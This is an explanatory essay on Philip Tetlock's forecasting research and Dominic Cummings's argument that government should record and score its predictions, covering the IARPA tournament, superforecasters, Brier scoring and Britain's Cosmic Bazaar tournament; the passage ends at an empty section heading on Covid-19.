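# Dominic Cummings and superforecasting: the case for scoring government's predictions

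## What Tetlock's research measured and what it found

Dominic Cummings is a British political strategist. He advised Michael Gove at the Department for Education until 2014, directed Vote Leave, the campaign that won the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and was Boris Johnson's chief adviser in Downing Street from July 2019 to November 2020. Since about 2014 he has argued, including in a 2015 review, that government should record its predictions as numbers, score them once the outcomes are known, and learn from the scores. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied since the 1980s how well people predict political events and whether they can improve. Cummings's argument relies on this research, so it is weaker if Tetlock's results are weaker than their reputation.

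### The 2005 study of experts

Tetlock's first large study ran for almost twenty years before he published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. It is usually said to include 284 experts and about 28,000 forecasts, though *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of forecasts nearer 29,000. Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes based on how likely each seemed. For example, experts judged whether a government would lose, hold or gain ground at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The typical expert had a doctorate and twelve years in the field.

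The book became famous for finding that these people barely beat chance, meaning a forecast that gives each of the three outcomes a 33% probability. They did worse than a simple rule that projects the recent past forward, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models.

Popular retellings of this result tend to omit several qualifications. The experts did far better than the study's untrained participants, Berkeley undergraduates whose performance Collins calls "truly woeful", so the book doesn't support replacing experts with the general public. Chance was also harder to beat than it sounds. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, so no expert could earn credit for knowing that GDP will not grow by a million per cent. Collins grants this but thinks the projection rule is the proper benchmark anyway, and the experts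 still did badly against it. The experts also had little reason to try hard. As Tetlock and colleagues concede, the study had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

The experts also differed widely in accuracy. Their style of thinking made a difference, but years of experience and forecasting within their own speciality did not. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate, and when an outcome surprised them, they moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, against 19% for hedgehogs. But foxes had their own weakness in judging detailed scenarios. When Tetlock asked them for separate probabilities on a set of scenarios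 about Quebec leaving Canada, their answers added up to 2.09 instead of 1.

In the book, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of the individual hedgehogs, because their extreme mistakes were in different directions and partly cancelled out. This finding is directly relevant to the later research.

### Scoring a forecast

Tetlock's later work used the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For each possible outcome, take the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), square it, and add up the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 80%, and therefore gives 20% to its not happening:

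- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.
- If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28.

A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.5 either way. Zero is perfect, and 2, the worst possible score, goes to someone who was certain and wrong. (Some researchers use a halved version that runs from 0 to 1, so scores from different papers do not always compare.)

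Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster correctly believes an event is 80% likely, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Saying 100% to sound decisive gives a worse score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and saying 50% to be cautious gives 0.5, which is worse still.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Judging this takes dozens of forecasts at least. Calibration alone isn't enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That person lacks resolution, the ability to tell the wet days from the dry ones, which the Brier score rewards along with calibration.

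### The IARPA tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a forecasting tournament. Many people gave probabilities for the same precisely worded questions, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the answers were known.

The intelligence community selected the questions, each of which had a deadline and an answer that outsiders could check. In one, forecasters estimated the probability that Silvio Berlusconi would leave office, by any route, before 1 January 2012. They had to answer in numbers because words are too vague. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) retell an example from the Bay of Pigs. The US joint chiefs of staff thought the invasion plan had roughly a 30% chance of success and told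 President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean higher odds.

Five university-based teams then competed, each recruiting its own forecasters and combining their answers in its own way. Forecasters could revise a probability as often as they liked until the question closed. IARPA averaged the scores over time, so a team gained by being right early. The benchmark was the unweighted average of forecasts from a control group whose members worked alone and without training. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled that IARPA considered beating this benchmark by 20% an ambitious goal for the first year, and that the goal for the fourth was 50%.

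The Good Judgment Project (GJP), which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, passed the fourth-year goal in the first year. Tetlock and colleagues reported that its best method beat the control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Beating the control group by 60% means having a Brier score 60% lower, not being right 60% more often. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year. Tetlock has acknowledged that some of the margin had little to do with science, because the rivals were mismanaged and GJP had a better project manager.

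### How the Good Judgment Project won

GJP randomly assigned volunteers in the tournament to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, so it could test whether training and teamwork caused differences in accuracy or were only correlated with them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, which covered 199 questions. More than 2,200 people started the first year. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men and 76% were US citizens, so they were not representative of the general population. The project paid them a small flat fee regardless of accuracy.

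The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average the estimates they could find, and to watch for overconfidence and other biases. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that it improved accuracy by about 10%, and the benefit lasted through a tournament year of eight to ten months.

Teams of up to 25 people shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning online. Tetlock and colleagues credit this kind of collaboration, in which they include prediction markets, with improving accuracy by roughly another 10% over working alone. Many psychologists would have expected the opposite, on the theory that independent errors cancel out while groups talk themselves into mistakes. Tetlock's explanation is that virtual teams with no leader and no face-to-face meetings are unlikely to fall into groupthink.

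Then there was selection. At the end of each year the project took its top 2%, named them superforecasters and put them to work together. In the second year there were sixty, in five teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues give these average Brier scores for that year, by the point in a question's life at which people made the forecast:

| Forecasters, second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
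|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These are raw averages, and forecasters chose which questions to answer, so small differences mean little. For their main tests, the researchers standardised the scores within each question. Still, the superforecasters did much better than everyone else. Their first-week forecasts were about as good as the last-week forecasts of trained people working alone. The benefit of training seems less consistent. At every stage it helped people who worked alone, but in teams it shows up only in the middle weeks.

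As a group, the top 2% did not slip back towards the average in the following year, as they should have if they had merely been lucky. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, puts the share who kept their status from one year to the next at roughly 70%. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), who studied 743 forecasters over two years, also found skill to be surprisingly consistent. So some people are better at forecasting than others. It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' lead was talent, because they also got strong team-mates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against about 1.6 on ordinary teams. Nobody assigned the title at random to measure its effect alone, and Tetlock and colleagues list that among the experiments still to run.

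The largest single gain came from aggregation, which combined thousands of opinions into one probability. GJP averaged the forecasts on a scale of odds, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then extremised the average, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. GJP extremised because each forecaster holds only part of the available information. If ten people each arrive at 80% from different evidence, someone with all ten pieces of evidence would be surer than 80%.

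The formula raises the odds to a power. An average of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. With a power of 2, that becomes 16 to 1, and 16/17 is about 94%. In general, for an average *p* and a power *a*:

new probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

GJP had to estimate the power from earlier data (the 2 here is only an illustration), because extremising can make scores worse. Moving a forecast from 80% to 94% lowers the Brier score from 0.08 to about 0.007 if the event happens, but raises it from 1.28 to about 1.77 if it does not. Extremising therefore improves the average score only if events with an average forecast of 80% happen more than about 87% of the time. It did improve the scores of GJP's crowd. Tetlock and colleagues credit the whole algorithm with a further 35% improvement over a simple average, and report that the project's best methods were on the right side of 50/50 on 86.2% of daily forecasts.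 Mellers told the same 2015 class that extremising did little for superforecasters, because they had already pooled what they knew.

Better recruitment accounted for about 10% of GJP's advantage over the other research programmes. These percentages can't be added together because each has a different baseline.

Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters were well calibrated overall but leaned towards overconfidence, especially when they were certain. When forecasters said 100% during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

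### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data by about 30%. It goes back to David Ignatius's November 2013 column in The Washington Post, *More Chatter Than Needed*, which relied on an unnamed participant in the project. In 2015 Tetlock said he could discuss the comparison only because Ignatius had written about it, and gave the margin as 25 or 30%. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a paper from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later gave it as "over 30%".

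The number is based on an unpublished study. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared two sets of probabilities for 139 questions from the tournament's third year. One set came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded on outcomes and the prices served as forecasts. The other came from GJP's most accurate aggregation method, which used weighting and extremising. GJP's error was 34.7% lower than the market's.

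That comparison differs from the one in the claim. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, acknowledged in 2022 that the GJP figure came from a pool of regular forecasters and superforecasters, and that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

Their clarification followed *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by Leech and Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb. They call the 30% claim a common misconception and argue that part of GJP's lead came from its statistical methods rather than its forecasters. When they compared the two groups' prediction markets, the amateurs and the analysts performed about equally. The simple average of GJP's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's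 team had also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although it replied that several other GJP methods came within 2%. Leech and Yagudin's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the Institute for Progress, put the amateurs' like-for-like advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

Good Judgment can partly answer this with results from the fourth year, when superforecasters had a prediction market to themselves. On the same questions, their market was about as accurate as the aggregation method that had beaten the analysts the year before. If that also held in the third year, superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market comfortably. This is a fair inference, but it combines results from two different years, and nobody has published a direct test.

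It is also unclear how well that market represented the analysts' ordinary work of writing reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, judged the market more accurate than the reports. But the reports were in words, so to score them they needed five other analysts to read them and guess what probabilities the writers had in mind. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, pointed out that the five readers' scores for the reports rose and fell almost exactly with the scores for their own forecasts (a correlation of 0.98), so the reports' apparent accuracy may have depended on who was reading them. An earlier study of intelligence reports was more favourable. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers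 and found that the forecasts were very well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident.

A large crowd of volunteers without clearances, aided by good statistics, still did at least as well as analysts trading in what seems to have been a thin market. That is surprising, because only the analysts could read classified information, but it does not show that generalists beat specialists. Leech and Yagudin report that on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were only 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did equally well on 38 near-term questions in a tournament about risks to humanity, including AI.

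### What kind of question the evidence covers

GJP's results come from short-range questions chosen because they were answerable. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. According to Kokotajlo, IARPA tried to pick questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. That is sensible for a contest, because questions with near-certain answers do not separate good forecasters from bad ones, but it leaves out most of the unlikely catastrophes that governments worry about.

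There is little evidence on longer-range forecasts. In *Long range subjective probability* (2016), researchers scored judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Kokotajlo interprets the wider literature as showing that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less predictable five or more years ahead.

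Even at short range, you can learn very little about a forecaster from one question. In September 2011, GJP's volunteers estimated the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, which matched the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a clash. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

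At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forecasting and Anticipatory Thinking* (2018), the psychologist Gary Klein said it was a mistake to judge analysts on accuracy alone, because a forecast also has to be useful, and organisations often suppress the insight they need. He gave the example of an analyst who told superiors, some years before it happened, that Germany could reunify. The report came out with so many caveats that it barely resembled the original thesis.

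## Cummings's case that government should score its predictions

### From complexity to scoring

Cummings began a long 2014 essay on the failings of Westminster and Whitehall (the central civil service and its departments) by explaining why prediction is difficult. He argued that modern societies depend on networks in which a small failure can cascade into a large one, so forecasting is hard even over short periods and most plans fail. Even chess, with 32 pieces and simple rules, has more possible games than anyone could check, and politicians deal with far more complicated things.

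He argued that science and markets cope with this because they can correct their errors without needing a wise chief to decide everything. Scientists publish their work so that others can test it, and markets let many people experiment at once.

In his view, politics has no equivalent. Most of his evidence came from three years at the Department for Education, where he said he never met anyone whom the department had fired for incompetence. By the time a contract went wrong, the official who signed it and that official's managers had usually changed jobs, so nobody had to answer for it. He also cited a Royal Statistical Society survey that asked 100 MPs for the probability of two heads in two tosses of a fair coin. Only 40% got it right, though about three-quarters said they were confident with numbers.

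The contrast with markets is less clear than this suggests. In his account of the referendum campaign, *Dominic Cummings: how the Brexit referendum was won* (2017), Cummings himself complained that the bankers who failed in 2008 largely escaped responsibility and went back to doing the same things. But his argument requires only that governments rarely check their predictions against what happened, not that markets work perfectly.

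In *Superforecasting could spark a revolution in politics* (2015), his *Spectator* review of Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book, Cummings wrote that political forecasts are usually too vague for anyone to judge later who was right. Tetlock had shown that researchers can score political forecasts if the questions are precise, and that forecasters can improve. So a government that scored its own predictions could cheaply build the error correction it lacks.

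Cummings later argued, in a post excerpted in *Real expertise versus bogus expertise* (2026), that a field can produce real experts only if its events are regular enough to predict and people get good feedback on their mistakes. Physics and fighting meet both conditions, while politics and forecasting recessions mostly do not. In a companion post, listed in the reader's guide *Choice Writings of Dominic Cummings* as "'Expertise', prediction and noise", he asks why government fails to develop this kind of expertise.

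Scoring can meet one of these two conditions, by giving people feedback, but it can't make events more regular. If political events followed no pattern, the scores would be noise and nobody could learn from them. The best evidence that they do follow patterns is that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters stayed ahead from one year to the next, which they could not have done if the questions had been unpredictable. But those questions were short-range, so the case for scoring is strong for next quarter's decisions and much weaker for the effects of a policy ten or twenty years away.

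In 2015 Cummings presented scoring as something a willing minister could simply start doing. In his later writing on Substack, he became less interested in improving the existing system of government. The same guide summarises him as arguing that "the government does not control the government" and that most of its institutions need dismantling and rebuilding.

### Where the review overstates the research

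Cummings wrote in the review that the Good Judgment Project won so easily that "the tournament was shut down early". In fact, IARPA dropped the rival teams but kept the winners going until 2015. The mistake makes little difference to his argument, since dropping the rivals is also a sign of a clear win.

Cummings's claim that superforecasters "comfortably" beat the average intelligence analyst matters more, because nobody has the individual-level data to support it. He also credited the victory to "a few hundred ordinary people and simple maths", but there were far more volunteers than that, and all of them were graduates.

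He was on firmer ground with training, where his figure of a 10% gain from a 60-minute tutorial is close to the researchers' own.

Cummings overstated Tetlock's findings again in 2017, when he wrote that the pundits most often on television are the least accurate and gave the broadcasters Robert Peston, Jon Snow and Evan Davis as examples. Tetlock's experts were anonymous, so his study can't show how accurate these three are.

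### The comparison with medicine

The review's main analogy is with medicine. Doctors once relied on prestige and had a grim record, Cummings wrote, until statisticians brought in randomised controlled trials in the 1920s. The doctors resisted and lost, and the new methods saved millions of lives. He expected politics to go the same way, with Whitehall in the role of the resisting doctors. (His date is early. Ronald Fisher worked out randomised experiments in the 1920s, but for farming. Most historians start the modern medical trial with the British test of streptomycin against tuberculosis in the late 1940s.)

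The analogy with medical trials partly holds. In a good trial, researchers state beforehand what they will measure and when, so they can't pick a flattering result afterwards. A forecasting question with a deadline and an agreed source does the same for a prediction. Both methods also threaten senior people, because a junior doctor or official may turn out to be right.

But a Brier score measures how well officials predict, and can't show whether a policy worked, as a randomised trial could. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients at random and compare them with the rest, so they can attribute any large difference to the drug. A Brier score has no comparison group. Suppose officials give an 85% chance that 10,000 people on a job-training scheme will be in work within a year, and they are. The officials score well, but nobody has learned whether the scheme helped, because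 those people might have found work anyway. Officials could also score very well by correctly predicting that their own policy will fail.

The same gap appears when a minister chooses between two policies. Forecasters can estimate what will happen under each, but the government will adopt only one, so nobody can score the forecasts for the other. A randomised pilot addresses this by trying both at once in different places.

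Cummings's claim that training improves forecasts is supported by the kind of evidence used in medicine, a randomised trial in which the Good Judgment Project assigned volunteers to training at random. The trial measured the accuracy of forecasts, not the quality of decisions. Cummings's estimate that the benefits could run to "trillions of pounds and millions of lives" depends on better forecasts leading to better government, which the tournament did not test.

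### What he wanted people to do

Cummings's 2015 review urged readers to ask their MPs whether they had done Tetlock's training, and suggested a website to track candidates' answers before the next election. He thought voters should expect everyone who seeks high office to have done this training. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong forum discussion, *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action 2*, he said that significantly improving the decisions of the 100 most powerful people in Britain, or the world, would cost less than a million dollars.

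The website would record only whether MPs had attended the course, so an MP could learn nothing and still get a tick. Publishing MPs' scores would be a better test, but it would be much harder to get MPs to accept. Training individuals also misses the largest gain in Tetlock's results, which came from combining many people's forecasts.

In 2017 Cummings also proposed that political programmes demand numerical predictions from guests on precise questions, then show each guest's record on screen at the next appearance. Guests would agree in advance to admit a specific error if events proved them wrong. For those who refused to give numbers, he suggested a protocol for converting their vague remarks into probabilities.

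That last idea faces a problem researchers have already met with intelligence reports, where the scores seemed to depend on who was reading the words. Pundits also may not be trying to be right. A discussion published by Edge describes Dick Morris, who predicted on Fox News in 2012 that Mitt Romney would surge, and later explained that he had known the campaign was falling apart and wanted to cheer up his own side. A public record would make this more embarrassing, but it would only change the behaviour of people whose audiences care about accuracy.

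Cummings doesn't always meet his own standard. According to The Spectator's *Dominic Cummings* (2025), he predicted at a London event in October 2025 that a general election was unlikely before 2029 and that the Conservatives would get rid of Kemi Badenoch "after the May elections". The report quotes no percentages, and the second prediction has no end date. In his referendum essay he was more than 95% confident that David Cameron would have won with a first-rate campaign manager, but even with a number, that claim can't be scored because nobody can observe what would have happened.

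Cummings's most useful proposal for government was to break vague questions into clusters of precise ones. "Will Britain leaving the EU be a success?" is too vague to score, so he suggested asking dozens of narrower questions that together give part of an answer. Tetlock described the same difficulty in 2015, writing that questions have to be small enough to settle but should still bear on the big debates.

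An invented example shows how this might work in a department. Officials are replacing the computer system that pays farmers, and they tell the minister that the project is "broadly on track and should mean faster payments next year". Nobody could ever prove this wrong. A version that they could score is:

*Will the department have paid at least 90% of eligible 2027 claims by 31 December 2027, according to its own published statistics?*

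Now suppose the project manager says 90%, the finance director 60% and an official in a regional office 40%. The minister already knows that the people closest to the project disagree. If the department misses the target, their Brier scores are 1.62, 0.72 and 0.32. If it succeeds, they are 0.02, 0.32 and 0.72. One result is little evidence of how well any of them forecasts, but after fifty such questions the minister would know whether the things the project manager calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

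The question should also be one of several. Officials could reach 90% by paying the small, easy claims first and leaving the large farms until spring, so a second question should cover the share of the money paid out. Others could cover the cost of the system and the number of payments that farmers successfully dispute.

Asking for exact numbers is worthwhile, even though a figure such as 60% can look falsely precise. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from the geopolitical tournament into the broad categories that phrases such as "likely" imply, and the rounding made the forecasts less accurate.

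Brexit shows that a cluster of forecasts can't settle whether a policy is wise. In 2019 Nesta, a British innovation foundation, ran a public forecasting challenge much like the one Cummings had in mind. More than 600 people forecast what would happen to the original deadline for leaving, and their final consensus gave an 83% probability to the extension that followed. This was a good forecast about the process, but it had no bearing on whether leaving was wise. Someone who cares most about national control and someone who cares most about trade could agree on every forecast in the cluster and still disagree about the policy. In *Q and A*, on his Substack, Cummings says people will go on arguing about how to measure Brexit's success, among other things.

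### The referendum that the superforecasters got wrong

The most awkward case for Cummings is the 2016 referendum, which his own campaign won. The superforecasters' probability of a Leave win appeared regularly on Twitter during the campaign. According to a critical blog post, *Not so Superforecasting* (2016), it never rose above about 40% and was 24% on polling day, when Leave won with 52% of the vote.

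The final forecast scores (0.24 − 1)² + (0.76 − 0)² = 1.16, against 0.5 for a forecast of 50%. Averaging over the campaign, as IARPA did, would still give a score worse than 0.5, because even a forecast of 40% scores 0.72. The betting market did worse. Slade (2016), in *Brexit Shows Betting Markets Are Not a Silver Bullet*, reported that Betfair's odds gave Remain an 88% chance shortly before the last polls closed, which scores 1.55.

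Still, a forecast of 24% leaves a real chance that the event will happen. Gelman (2016) argued in *Of polls and prediction markets* that outsiders at 4 to 1 should win 20% of the time, so one upset can hardly prove the betting odds wrong.

The Leave win is some evidence against the superforecasters. On one theory, events they put at 24% happen 24% of the time; on another, such events happen half the time. A Leave win is about 2.1 times as likely under the second theory (0.5/0.24), so someone who had favoured the first by 10 to 1 should now favour it by about 5 to 1. That is a real loss of confidence, but a long record of good forecasts can outweigh it.

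Tetlock gave much the same defence. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times suggested to him that the miss made the superforecasters' success on the 2014 Scottish referendum look like luck. Tetlock replied that this would be plausible if they had forecast only those two votes, but that they had a much longer record of doing better than chance or individual specialists. That is a fair reply, but the record covers hundreds of questions of many kinds, so it can't show that they are good at referendums in particular.

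According to the blogger, Cummings also supported the superforecasters on Twitter. The blogger thought he was too lenient, suspecting that most of them were American and had relied too much on London's media, when the polls for most of June had pointed to a very close result.

Cummings's account of the campaign explains some of his leniency. He wrote that Leave needed a string of events, many of them unlikely or no better than 50-50, and that anyone who claimed to have always known the result was fooling themselves. About 600,000 people voting the other way would have reversed it. This is a good defence of a low forecast in 2015, but a weaker one of a low forecast on polling day, when most of those unlikely events had already happened. A better excuse for the final 24% may be his claim that the polls' late movement towards Remain came partly from pollsters changing their methods, which would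 have misled forecasters who trusted the polls.

### His warning about betting markets

Cummings drew a different lesson from the referendum, about treating prices as forecasts. In a passage quoted in *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action 2*, he said he knew of at least two hedge funds whose private data, in the last fortnight before the vote, had shown something between a tie and a 52–48 win for Leave. Those figures are vote shares, so a fund that expected 52–48 would have put the chance of a Leave win well above 52%. Two years later, Bloomberg reported that hedge funds had hired YouGov and at least five other polling companies. *Hedge funds shorting the referendum* (2018), a blog post that quotes the story, considers it short on facts.

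A fund with such data had a reason to mislead everyone else. Currency traders were watching the betting odds, and the betting market was tiny compared with the currency market. A fund could bet on Remain to push the odds towards Remain and help keep the pound high, then sell pounds and profit when the pound fell. Cummings had no evidence that anyone did this, but he asked why clever people with a lot of money at stake would not, and how far anyone should then trust betting markets on such events.

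The standard reply, from the economist Robin Hanson, an advocate of prediction markets, is that other traders can make easy money by correcting a price that somebody has pushed away from the truth. The LessWrong commenter who relayed this reply noted that a fund may still be willing to lose a million on the bets to gain a billion on the currency. The commenter suggested a larger betting market, which would cost more to move.

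Prices can also be wrong without manipulation, so bad odds on polling day are weak evidence of it. Auld and Linton (2019), in *The Behaviour of Betting and Currency Markets*, found that both Betfair and the sterling market appeared inefficient in absorbing the results as they came in on the night of the count.

The warning also applies to Cummings's own proposal, even if no money changes hands. The Brier score rewards honesty only when forecasters care more about their score than about what other people will do with the forecast. An official whose project will lose its funding if the stated chance of success falls below 70% has a reason to say 75%. To get honest forecasts, a department would need some from people who would lose nothing if ministers cancelled the project.

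## The dispute with Whitehall and the attempts to use forecasting in government

### Whether Whitehall ignored the research

In the 2015 review, Cummings wrote that Whitehall had "ignored this entire research programme" and wasn't scoring its predictions because scoring threatens the prestige of senior people.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's official economic forecasts, opened in 2010 and has published reviews of its forecasting errors since 2011. The law requires a review every year. The OBR had therefore been publicly comparing its predictions with outcomes for four years when Cummings complained that government ignored this practice, so his charge was too sweeping.

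Intelligence analysts had taken a step towards predictions that could be scored. Defence Intelligence developed a common scale of likelihood in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story, and analysts across British intelligence now use an updated form of it. The scale ties words such as "likely" to a range of percentages, so that writers and readers understand them in roughly the same way.

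Cummings was asking for more than this. The OBR reviews an institution's forecasts of things like growth and borrowing, but a minister can't learn from those reviews which officials have good judgement or whether a department's IT projects finish on time. The intelligence scale makes a prediction clear enough to score, but somebody still has to check it afterwards, and British military intelligence didn't routinely do that.

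Analysts also avoid giving an exact probability. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* explains that most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That's a reasonable worry, but the ranges are wide. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) points out that "likely" in the American version of the scale covers everything from 55% to 80%. If an event has an 80% chance and the reader takes "likely" to mean 55%, the reader's expected Brier score worsens from 0.32 to 0.445.

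By 2019 the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the Cabinet Office, was running an exercise much closer to what Cummings wanted. It asked 81 officials for numerical probabilities on near-future questions and ranked the results. In early 2020 it named four of its top five forecasters, while the fifth, a senior Whitehall civil servant, stayed anonymous. The team also surveyed more than 500 policymakers and found signs of overconfidence in over two-thirds.

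### Cummings in Downing Street

On 2 January 2020, three weeks after Johnson's election victory, Cummings advertised on his blog for data scientists, economists, project managers and "weirdos" to work in Downing Street. He wanted government to use tools including Tetlock's and IARPA's forecasting tournaments, which he thought could easily handle clusters of questions on subjects such as Brexit.

One of Cummings's first recruits was Andrew Sabisky, who described himself as a superforecaster. Sabisky resigned in mid-February, within days of the press noticing him, over past comments about eugenics, race and giving psychoactive drugs to all schoolchildren. When reporters asked Cummings whether he regretted the appointment, he told them to read Tetlock "instead of political pundits who don't know what they're talking about" (Dunn, 2020, *Better explanations translate into better predictions*).

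A good forecasting record is evidence that someone judges probabilities well, but it has little bearing on whether that person should advise a prime minister. The appointment also made poor use of the research, because a single forecaster can't provide the gains that come from combining many people's forecasts.

Tetlock defended the method but not the hire. He told the New Statesman that pundits do other things besides forecasting, such as telling stories, making moral judgements and drawing lessons from history. He had already complained, in the 2017 edition of his book on experts, that "know-nothings" were using it to claim that knowledge is useless. But he agreed with Cummings that tournaments let politicians check the records of the people who advise them. He called this "not just a Dom-thing or a Tory-thing" and said it would be unfortunate if the public came to link it with one political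 view. He also suggested that the Conservatives might be open to tournaments because they worried that experts in some fields opposed their agenda, but a tournament might show that those experts were right.

The Labour peer Andrew Adonis, who ran Tony Blair's Downing Street policy unit, had never heard of superforecasting before the affair but became a supporter after reading Tetlock. In *Superforecasting can be a tremendously useful tool*, he called the method ideologically neutral and wanted government to use it more systematically. He objected to Cummings, who he thought was using predictive and marketing techniques to work out which right-wing ideas voters would accept and which institutions would be easiest to bring down. He named the Treasury, the HS2 railway and the BBC as recent targets.

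Adonis offered no evidence that Cummings had used forecasts in this way, and a politician can misuse opinion polls just as easily. But scoring still allows one form of the abuse Adonis feared, because somebody has to choose the questions. An adviser who wanted to cancel HS2 could ask forty questions about its cost overruns and none about the adviser's own projects, and still score every forecast honestly.

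Adonis ended with a forecast that iconoclasts like Cummings "rarely last long", but he gave no probability or date. Cummings left Downing Street that November.

### Cosmic Bazaar

In April 2020, two months after Sabisky's resignation, the government started an internal forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. The forecasters included diplomats, police officers and spies. There were 30 to 40 questions open at a time, including whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date, how much Arctic sea ice would retreat and how far Covid infection rates would fall. Forecasters could use only public information. They were anonymous, so a junior data scientist could argue with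 an ambassador. The prizes were virtual badges and branded notebooks.

The average was only about eight forecasts per person, and about 200 people took part regularly.

Cummings was still chief adviser at the time, but he doesn't seem to have created the tournament. The Economist traced the idea to IARPA's programmes and mentioned him only for publicising Tetlock. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment ran the tournament. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, that office dates from 2005 and looks after the skills of more than 1,700 government analysts. So the people who set up Britain's largest tournament were the sort of permanent officials he had accused of ignoring the research.

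It's hard to tell how well it worked, because the government seems to have published no overall accuracy figures. Ciocca and colleagues praise its "amazing results", but they mean the number of people who used it. A man who trains British analysts told The Economist that the top 20 or so were "incredibly accurate", but with 1,300 people taking part, some of the top 20 would look impressive through luck alone.

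According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, the tournament was meant especially for long-range forecasts of problems that get less attention during a crisis. In October 2020, answers to a question about Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity there was higher than analysts had thought. Closer examination proved the forecasters right. If the story is accurate, the tournament changed what analysts paid attention to, which is more than most forecasting projects can show. But this is a single success, reported by officials who had good reason to remember it.

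By February 2023 the tournament had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), its American counterpart. The two platforms agreed to ask identical questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet, and INFER lists 1 January 2024 as the closing date. Cosmic Bazaar has probably shut since then. A former Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that Britain "closed its internal forecasting market". The essay doesn't name the market or give a date, but Cosmic Bazaar is the only obvious candidate.

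### Covid-19 as a test

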